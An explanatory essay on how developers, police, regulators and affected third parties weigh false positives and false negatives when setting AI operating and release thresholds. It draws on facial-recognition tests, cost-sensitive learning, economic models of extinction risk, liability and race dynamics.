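# Setting AI deployment risk thresholds when developers and affected third parties weigh errors differently

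## What a risk threshold is and who pays when it is wrong

A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which no one may release or use a system. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used such limits for decades. They are newer in artificial intelligence, where the developer, the organisation that bought the system, or a regulator usually sets them. Other people suffer much of the harm from a badly chosen threshold, and they may care far more than those who set it about one kind of mistake and far less about another.

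Systems already in use have a more everyday threshold, which sets how readily they act. For example, on 23 February 2024 police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, near London Bridge station after a street camera system matched his face to a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. The officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

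The system turns each passing face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on the watchlist, as Holgate and Farbey explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court judgment in a case that Thompson later brought. Each comparison yields a similarity score. If the score exceeds a pre-set number, the software alerts officers, who look at the two images and decide what to do.

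That pre-set number is the operating threshold, the score at which a running system acts. It determines the mix of two kinds of error. In a false positive, the system acts when it should not, as with Thompson. In a false negative, it fails to act when it should, as when a wanted man walks past the camera without triggering an alert.

Moving the operating threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured this trade-off in the NEC software that the London force was using. Recruited subjects walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times, and Mansfield ran the video through the software at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.56, the software recognised 94% of people on the watchlist and wrongly matched 1.15% of people who were not on it. At 0.64, it made no false matches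 but recognised only 79% of those on the watchlist.

The test watchlist held 178,000 faces, far more than the police load in practice, and the chance of a false match grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. For a list of 10,000, Mansfield expected a false match rate of 0.065% at the lower setting (0.56) and under 0.004% at the higher one (0.64). In a crowd of 30,000, the system would flag about 20 innocent people at 0.56 and at most about one at 0.64, before any officer has looked at the pictures. But at 0.64 it would miss 21 of every 100 wanted people who pass, compared with 6 at 0.56. Only a better system reduces both kinds of error at once. Earlier versions of the same software had recognised about 72% of listed people, with one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. At its default setting of 0.60, the newer version recognised 89%, with one false alert per 6,000, on a longer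 watchlist.

The two errors hurt different people. A passer-by who is not on a watchlist has little to fear from a false negative and a good deal to fear from a false positive. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of a rival product, makes the same judgement about people whom the cameras scan. A false negative harms the missed offender's later victims. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and over a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. Either error can therefore harm members of the public, who do not set the threshold.

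The choice of threshold affects who gets stopped as well as how many, because false positives do not fall evenly on passers-by. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people the software wrongly matched in Mansfield's test were Black, although Black subjects made 29% of the walks. At 0.60 and above, there were too few false matches to show a statistically significant imbalance.

The two errors also differ in how visible they are. Thompson knew at once that the system had misidentified him, and he could sue; the police eventually agreed to pay him a settlement. A missed match leaves almost no record, because the software immediately deletes the data of unmatched faces and the police delete each watchlist within a day. In the litigation, the claimants argued that the force's later policy left officers too much discretion. Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim without deciding how many errors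 are too many, and left the merits of the technology to the police.

### Deciding whether to release a model

An operating threshold applies once a system is in use. Whether to release the system at all is a separate decision. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the feared outcome of release is a catastrophe, such as a model helping a terrorist group acquire a biological weapon. A developer can't manage that risk by trial and error, the way a police force can count its false alerts every week and adjust the setting, because even one catastrophe would be too many.

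*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold in the strict sense specifies both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. It might require that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, with ability serving as a proxy for risk. For example, a developer might commit to adding protections before release if tests show that the model can give a novice working instructions for making a pathogen.

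A capability threshold is an imperfect stand-in for a risk threshold because risk also depends on how many groups attempt an attack. Suppose a regulator will accept an added chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year of a successful biological attack. Ten groups each make one attempt a year, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The model then adds about 2 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, which exceeds the limit. If only two groups try, the same model adds about 0.4 in 1,000, which is within the limit. Because the model's capabilities are the same in both cases, a capability threshold would either allow it in both or block it in both, and one of those decisions would be wrong.

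Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled because a limit on risk directly concerns harm to society, which is what people outside the company care about. It also allows a common unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company does not unknowingly tolerate ten times as much danger from cyberattacks as from pathogens. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see an uncomfortable estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

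Risk is hard to estimate. In the example above, somebody had to know that ten groups were trying rather than two. For real models, there are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Estimates therefore rely on modelling and expert judgement, which leave room for optimism. A firm that cannot change the limit has a strong incentive to lower its estimate instead. Compared with estimating risk, testing what a model can do is fairly straightforward.

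There is also an objection in principle that a general-purpose model is like electricity, and nobody holds the power company responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept this concern and answer that regulators would have to specify which effects count, perhaps starting with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held accountable.

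They recommend a compromise in which a company first states how much risk it would accept, then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then sets its capability thresholds where the estimated risk would exceed the accepted level. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds, with risk estimates as one consideration among several until they become more reliable. They add that regulators are the most legitimate parties to choose the acceptable level. The compromise makes decisions easier to carry out, but someone still has to make the hard estimate of how dangerous a given ability would be, and a mistake in that estimate affects every release that the capability threshold governs.

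The European Union's AI Act relies on a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model, and attaches extra duties to models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Koessler and colleagues consider this measure suitable as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, but not for deciding whether a model may be released.

Any risk threshold also needs a baseline. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a system poses with its safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk that it adds to what other available systems already pose. In the example of the ten groups, suppose that a competitor's model, already on sale, raises each group's chance of success to 2.8 in 10,000. The new model's absolute risk is still 2 in 1,000, double the limit, but its marginal risk is 0.2 in 1,000, well within it. Where a danger existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer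 to count only the increase, but they point out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems, or whose. They also note that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could end up behaving recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A company with no written threshold still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. Its revealed risk tolerance is the level of risk it must find acceptable for its decisions to make sense given its own estimates. If it estimates a 2% chance of disaster and releases the model, its revealed tolerance is at least 2%.

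### Who chooses and who is exposed

Five parties recur in these decisions. The developer builds the system. The buyer, such as a police force or a hospital, pays for it and often sets the operating threshold. The user, such as an officer watching for alerts, a nurse or a person typing into a chatbot, works with the system or relies on it directly. The regulator sets conditions on the others. A third party is a person who is exposed to the system's failures but did not build it, buy it or choose to use it. The table shows who typically fills these roles in four cases.

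| Case | Who chooses the threshold | Who gains | Who is harmed by errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching in the street | The police force, often starting from the vendor's default | The police; people whom a wanted offender would have hurt | Innocent people whom officers stop; victims of offenders whom the system misses |
| Hospital alert for a dangerous infection | The hospital, often starting from the vendor's default | Patients whom staff treat sooner; the hospital | Patients whose illness the system misses; patients who get needless tests or drugs; staff whom false alarms distract |
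| Driverless car | The developer, within the regulator's conditions | Passengers; the developer; other road users, if the car is safer than a human driver | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers; passengers |
| Frontier model | Mostly the developer | The developer and its investors; users; the wider public, through research and cheaper services | Potentially anyone, in any country |

The hospital patient did not choose the alert system, so she counts as a third party, but she is exposed to both kinds of error and benefits when the system works. One could in principle ask her how many needless blood tests she would accept to avoid one missed infection, and her answer would be a sensible guide to setting the threshold. Thompson bore all the harm of one false positive but gained only what a slightly safer city is worth to one resident. A pedestrian falls between the two, since a driverless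 car that brakes more reliably than a person protects the same people it endangers. The group exposed to a frontier model has no natural boundary, because developers sell access worldwide and an attack can happen anywhere.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose decision produces it. The stop at London Bridge was one, though the settlement later moved part of its cost back to the police. Externalities can also be good. Someone who was never attacked, because officers had arrested the attacker the week before, benefited from the cameras without paying for them and will probably never know it.

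Expected loss is the sum of each bad outcome's probability times its cost, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £5 million accident carries an expected loss of £5,000. A party's break-even probability is the chance of failure at which going ahead and holding back have equal expected value for that party. If a launch would earn a company £10 million if the system works and cost it £90 million if the system fails, the company breaks even at a 10% chance of failure, because a 90% chance of gaining £10 million offsets a 10% chance of losing £90 million. A bystander who would get £10 worth of convenience from a working system and a £100,000 injury from a failure has a break-even probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the true chance of failure is between 1 in 10,000 and 10%, the company has good reason to launch and the bystander has good reason to object, even if they agree on how likely failure is.

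## How the acceptable error rate follows from the cost of each error

The arithmetic that gave the company and the bystander different break-even probabilities for a launch also gives the best operating threshold for a system already in use. Suppose a street camera has matched a passer-by to a face on the watchlist, and the match is right with probability *p*. Officers can stop the person or let them walk on. A stop is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and it then costs C<sub>FP</sub>, the cost of a false positive. Letting the person go is a mistake with probability *p*, and it then costs C<sub>FN</sub>, the cost of a false negative. The computer scientist Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that one should take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Stopping the person is at least as good as letting them go when

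(1 − *p*) × C<sub>FP</sub> ≤ *p* × C<sub>FN</sub>

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>).

This version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's general formula subtracts the cost of the correct decision in the same case from the cost of each error. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs, so nobody has to express them in money. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *k*) in any application.

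Suppose the police rate the harm of a missed suspect at 10 and the harm of a wrong stop at 1. They should then act on any match with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being right, or about 9%. A passer-by might also rate a missed suspect at 10 but rate a wrong stop at 20, because she would be the one questioned in the street. Her threshold is 20/30, or about 67%. They agree about matches below 9% and above 67%, and disagree about those in between.

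If 100 matches each have a 30% chance of being right, stopping all 100 people leads to 70 wrong stops on average, which count as 70 on the police's scale and 1,400 on the passer-by's. Letting them all go means missing 30 suspects on average, which counts as 300 on both scales. The police therefore prefer to stop everyone and the passer-by prefers to let everyone go, and each is reasoning correctly from their own weights.

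Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs the bank $20 because it annoys a customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%, even though the payment is then almost certainly genuine. For a $50 payment, the threshold is about 23%. The $20 cost of refusing a genuine payment covers only the bank's loss. A traveller whose card is refused at a hotel late at night may lose much more, but the bank has no reason to include that loss in its calculation.

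The formula requires a probability, and a similarity score isn't one. The chance that a face match is right also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance. Mansfield's figures for the lower setting imply about 20 false alerts in a crowd of 30,000, with 94% of wanted people recognised. At those rates, about 20% of alerts are right if five wanted people are present, and about 70% if 50 are. The police in the example would act on a typical alert in either crowd, but the passer-by would accept that only in the crowd with 50 wanted people.

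Elkan derives a correction for such a change in the base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases gives a new case a 90% probability of being positive. If only 1 in 100 cases is positive where the system is used, and nothing else differs, the correct probability is about 8%, just under the police's threshold.

Many systems don't base their threshold on the costs of errors. Standard learning methods aim for accuracy, as Elkan points out, so they implicitly use a 50% probability threshold, which is right only when the two errors are equally costly. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, calls that default "most likely not optimal" in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*.

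### The rule for releasing a model

A release decision has the same form. Write B for the gain if the release goes well, L for the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and *p* for the chance of catastrophe. Going ahead has a positive expected value when (1 − *p*) × B is greater than *p* × L, which means when

*p* < B / (B + L).

Banks face the same choice when deciding whether to make a loan. In a set of German credit records that Elkan discusses, the lender earns 1 from a borrower who repays and loses 5 on one who defaults, so it should lend if the chance of default is below 1 in 6. This is the same calculation as the earlier formula, where holding back a safe model is a false positive that loses B and releasing a disastrous one is a false negative that loses L.

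The following figures for an AI release are invented to illustrate the method.

| Party | Gain if the release goes well | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10 billion | $500 billion | about 2% |
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $100 trillion | about 0.1% |
| Outsiders | $20 billion | $99.5 trillion | about 0.02% |

The developer's loss stops at $500 billion because that is all the company is worth, and outsiders bear the rest of the loss. The remaining $70 billion of the gain goes to paying customers, who are assumed for simplicity to bear none of the loss.

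If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the developer can expect to gain $4.9 billion, while society can expect to lose about $900 billion. A developer that considers only its own finances would accept up to about 20 times the risk that society should accept and about 100 times what outsiders should accept.

At a risk of 0.05%, society as a whole expects to gain about $50 billion, while outsiders expect to lose about $30 billion. The developer and its customers could pay the outsiders $30 billion and still be better off, so in principle a deal could benefit everyone in expectation. Above 0.1%, no such deal exists, because outsiders expect to lose more than the developer and its customers expect to gain.

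### Why the parties disagree

In the release example, the parties could agree on the total gain and the total loss but still want different decisions, because their shares of each differ. Payments between them can reduce this kind of disagreement.

The police and the passer-by disagree about how bad a particular harm is. Payments may help here too, but information may also help. The police might give a wrong stop a weight above 1 if they interviewed the people they had wrongly stopped, and the passer-by might lower her weight of 20 if she learned that most such stops end within a minute.

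People can also disagree about the probability itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists published estimates of the chance that AI ends in human extinction or something close to it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, a group of "superforecasters" at 0.38%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. These figures concern AI as a whole over many decades, and a single release would carry only part of the risk. But if they did apply to the release in the table, it would be acceptable even for the outsiders at LeCun's estimate, only for the developer at the superforecasters', and for no one at Yudkowsky's. More evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, but it may come too late.

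Finally, two people can agree on the shares, the harms and the probabilities and still differ in how much they dislike a gamble. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the example of a coin toss that either doubles your remaining lifespan or kills you immediately. The expected number of years is the same whether you play or not, yet few people would play. The break-even formula doesn't account for this dislike of gambles when B and L are in dollars or years. To include it, economists convert both into utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person who experiences it.

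### How much depends on aversion to risk

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He imagines a planner who adds up everyone's utility. A person who consumes an amount *c* each year has utility

u(*c*) = ū + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

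and death has a utility of zero. The number γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, ū, which even infinite consumption cannot exceed. Jones sets ū so that a year of life for an average American is worth six times what that person consumes in a year, roughly $250,000 against $40,000.

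In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. The planner should keep it running until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). Beyond that point, another year's growth no longer justifies another year's risk. With γ at 1, the value of life rises so slowly that this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about 1 in 3. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the stopping point falls to five times annual consumption. A year of life is already worth six times annual consumption, so the planner should never start, whatever the value of γ. Jones describes the two yearly risks as "completely made up", so the useful result is how easily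 a change in the risk reverses the answer.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk of extinction when AI is adopted, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. He considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year and AI that makes consumption infinite immediately. He calculates each case with and without AI also halving the death rate, which would extend the average life to 200 years.

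| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

These figures are break-even probabilities from the same B / (B + L) formula, with utility in place of dollars. When γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 325 years of present consumption for each person alive, and the future with faster growth is worth about 342. B is therefore 17 and L is 325, which makes the break-even probability 17/342, or 4.9%. Growth adds little because an average American already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that consumption can bring. Halving the death rate raises the value of the future with AI to about 458, which makes B 133 and the break-even probability 29%. Longer lives and extinction are,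 as Jones puts it, in the same units, so the gain from longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

The results in the lower rows therefore depend heavily on whether AI would double the human lifespan, a medical forecast that the economic model cannot inform. The top row depends on utility having almost no upper limit. If γ is 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

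The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight the planner gives the future. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, sharply reducing the rate at which the planner discounts later years lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer.

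The calculation also explains why people with the same attitude to risk may want different thresholds. The poorer someone is, the more extra consumption is worth to them, so they gain more from the gamble. Bostrom extends the point to people who are old or ill, who have less to lose from an early launch. His simplest model counts only the life expectancy of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could extend that to 1,400. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33%.

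That simple version compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the danger, the best choice is often to delay by months or a few years, and risk aversion lengthens the delay. A 97% break-even probability is therefore a poor guide to when to launch, because launching at that risk can be better than never having the technology but much worse than waiting two years for a safer version.

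Growiec and Prettner make a comparison similar to Jones's and get much stricter answers. They assume growth of 30% a year after AI takes over and discount future utility at 3% a year. Their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction when the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2. The last figure is some 4,000 times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same coefficient. Most of the gap comes from where they place the zero point, the standard of living at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply a zero point about 47,000 times below present consumption, which makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption when the coefficient is 2. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, based on values of life already used in policy, so his results are better supported. Still, the comparison shows that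 a seemingly minor choice of scale can greatly change the threshold.

Both models treat the size of the risk as given. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much it is worth spending to reduce it. In his central case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction within a decade, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. The calculation places no value on future generations.

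This adds a condition to the release rule, since a risk below the break-even probability may still be too high if a modest sum would reduce it before release. The benefits of AI may also arrive more slowly than the dangers. According to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth speeds up only once machines can do nearly all the tasks that hold production back, whereas an attacker may need to break only one link, such as the financial system. An early release would then have a smaller B for the same L, and so a lower break-even probability.

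### Weaknesses of the method

Expected loss is the same total regardless of who bears the losses. A thousand people who each lose £10 count the same as one person who loses £10,000. Two-thirds of the people wrongly matched at the lowest setting in Mansfield's test were Black, but the expected loss would be identical if the errors had been spread evenly across racial groups. The total also doesn't depend on whether the people exposed had agreed to the risk. An analyst can give extra weight to losses that fall on the worst-off or on a single group, but the formula doesn't determine what those weights should be.

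Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would make the acceptable risk lower. The acceptable risk also depends on whose risk aversion, γ, goes into the calculation. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual willingness to gamble, will make the real decision, in which case their γ is the one that matters.

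The method is also unreliable when the loss is very large, because nobody can estimate the cost of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a factor of a hundred. If L is much larger than B, the break-even probability is roughly B/L, so a tenfold error in the loss produces a tenfold error in the threshold. In the AI release example, a loss of $10 trillion would give society a break-even probability of about 1%, and a loss of $1,000 trillion would give 0.01%.

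Uncertainty about the probability causes a related problem. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that a release carries a risk of 0.01%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 5%. The average is about 0.5%, five times society's break-even probability, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% possibility, about which the analyst probably knows least. Changing that 5% to 0.5% would bring the average below the threshold and reverse the decision. A police force can check its probabilities against the outcomes of past alerts. Similarly, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by trial for classifiers that rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but nobody can find the threshold for a catastrophe that way.

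One response is to count the loss of all future generations, because extinction would destroy them too. This makes L so large that almost no benefit to people now alive could justify any risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that such reasoning would also require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices, and that a democratic government could not base its policy on that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

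Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires a dollar value for each death. US agencies generally use about $10 million when they set health and safety rules, as Jones explains in an interview with Gilson (2026). This figure, called the value of a statistical life, applies to small risks spread over many people. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, but that doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for $10 million. At $10 million per death, the $100 trillion loss in the example corresponds to 10 million deaths. If all eight billion people died, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, and society's break-even probability for a $100 billion gain would fall to about 1 in 800,000.

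The dollar value placed on a life is open to dispute even for small risks. When Jones lowers it from $10 million to $5 million, the best level of spending on AI safety drops from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. Richer people will pay more to avoid a given risk, so an analyst who used each country's own figure would count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss than one in the United States.

The main defence of the method is that anyone who sets a threshold is already weighing the errors, even if they don't state the weights. Elkan shows that for a yes-or-no decision, the costs of the errors affect the choice only through a single number, the threshold. Conversely, any threshold implies a ratio of costs. A police force that stops people at a 20% chance of a correct match is acting as if a missed suspect were four times as bad as a wrong stop. A hospital that leaves its software at 50% is acting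 as if a missed infection were no worse than a false alarm, which few doctors would accept if asked.

The people who chose the threshold may have had other reasons. An official might hold, as a matter of rights, that the police should never stop anyone who is more likely innocent than guilty, and deny that this depends on comparing harms. The implied ratio doesn't show why the threshold was chosen, but it does give the rate at which the rule exchanges one kind of error for the other, and the people affected can judge whether that rate is tolerable.

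Suppose a developer claims that its model will bring society $100 billion in benefits, estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe, and releases it. The release is a good decision for society only if the catastrophe would cost at most $9.9 trillion, or just under a million lives at $10 million each. If the developer's safety documents describe a worse catastrophe, then by its own figures it should not have released the model.

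## Why a developer that does not pay for failures accepts more risk

A developer can release such a model without misjudging its own interests, because other people would bear most of the loss. This also affects how much it spends on safety. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is building a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. Extra safety work costing $0.7 billion would lower the chance of the disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. Society should want this work, because it reduces the expected loss by $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion), which is more than the work costs.

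If no court would make the developer pay for the disaster, and the developer's business would survive unharmed, it gains nothing by preventing the disaster. It would spend the $0.7 billion, and the $1 billion benefit would go to other people, which economists call an externality. The standard remedy in economics is to make the developer pay for whatever harm it causes. It would then count the $1 billion as its own saving and do the work without being told to.

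That remedy works only if the developer can pay. A company worth $500 billion that owes $1 trillion in damages goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the remaining $500 billion. The safety work therefore saves the company an expected $0.5 billion (0.1% of $500 billion). This is less than the work costs, so the company doesn't do it, even though it is legally liable for all the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

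A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court orders. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with only $30,000 loses the same amount whether an accident they cause costs others $30,000 or $100,000, so they have no more reason to prevent the more harmful accident.

In Shavell's model, taking care costs *x* and leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *H*. Society wants the level of care that minimises

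*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*.

A risk-neutral party whose assets *A* are smaller than *H* instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*.

The second expression does not depend on the size of the harm. If the disaster in the example cost $100 trillion rather than $1 trillion, society should be willing to pay up to $100 billion for the safety work, but the developer would still pay no more than $0.5 billion. A party with few enough assets takes no care at all, and may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

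These results hold under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less than reasonable care, and Shavell found that this makes the problem milder. In the example, a developer under strict liability expects to pay $1.5 billion in damages without the safety work and $1 billion with it, so it won't spend $0.7 billion on the work to save $0.5 billion. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard the work as reasonable care, doing it cuts the expected damages from $1.5 billion to zero, so the developer does it. But the courts have to know which precautions were reasonable, and for frontier models even the developers are often unsure.

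*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that firms with few assets take less care. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds little sign of this problem among the largest AI developers. However, that assessment considers losses only up to about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for a loss of that size, but not for a $1 trillion loss. Small companies can run out of money much sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the firms that sell AI legal advice as often young and short of funds, so an ordinary run of lawsuits could exceed everything they own.

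### Who is exposed and who is responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who is most responsible for addressing them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons.

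On a scale from 1 to 5, users and members of the public had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while developers of general-purpose AI typically got 3 or 4. Saeri and colleagues interpret the developers' vulnerability as exposure to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity rather than to the harm itself. For responsibility, both the developers and the group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while members of the public mostly got 2 or 3.

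Saeri and colleagues point out that the public is also the most exposed group in aviation and nuclear power, but that enforceable standards and liability in those industries put pressure on those who can prevent accidents. They consider such mechanisms new or missing for AI. Their survey of experts doesn't test whether developers take too much risk. It defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability to act and contribution to the harm, so a high responsibility rating for developers may partly reflect their ability to help. Many of the experts had volunteered, and people worried about AI may be more likely to do so.

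The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. On their scale, a financial loss of $100 billion was catastrophic, and a company worth $500 billion could pay for that. A million deaths was also catastrophic. At the usual US figure of $10 million per death, that would be a loss of $10 trillion, or 20 times what the company is worth.

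### What changes when there are several developers

Competition can make a developer careless even if it would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn ability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

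Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, and that a team cuts its safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, the range over which ability varies. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. Against this, the cut makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

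*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. With two teams and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls to zero, because losing to a rival is no longer so bad.

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and μ and *e* at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how able both are. Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. This can happen when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

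The percentages come from a race with one prize, one finish and no agreements between teams. Companies that sell competing models for years have more to lose from an early accident and more chances to agree on limits. Even so, the experts in the Delphi study gave competition between developers or states a 17% chance of contributing to a catastrophe by 2030.

Even if nobody is racing and every developer cares only about the common good, a harmful release also becomes more likely as more developers are able to make it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which considers several parties who can each take an action that affects everyone. Suppose that releasing a model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that each developer's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation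 of 1. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero. One developer acting alone would mistakenly release it about 16% of the time. If four developers decide independently, the model is released whenever the most optimistic of them estimates a value above zero, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.84<sup>4</sup>, or about 50%.

The result depends on the errors being independent. Developers who read the same research and run similar tests will probably make similar mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were.

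A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of two developers should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. Another remedy is a majority vote, and Bostrom and colleagues mention moral grounds for including everyone the decision would affect.

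Such deference also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If a release needed the approval of every regulator in the world, the most pessimistic one would decide, and useful models would go unreleased.

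### When a developer is too cautious

A developer that pays for its failures may take too little risk, because it keeps only part of the benefit when things go well. In the earlier release example, a model was worth $100 billion to society, and the developer kept $10 billion of that. Suppose courts make the developer pay for any disaster until its $500 billion runs out. The table applies the break-even formula to disasters of different sizes.

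| Loss in a disaster | Highest risk society should accept | Highest risk the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 33% | 4.8% |
| $1 trillion | 9% | 2% |
| $5 trillion | 2% | 2% |
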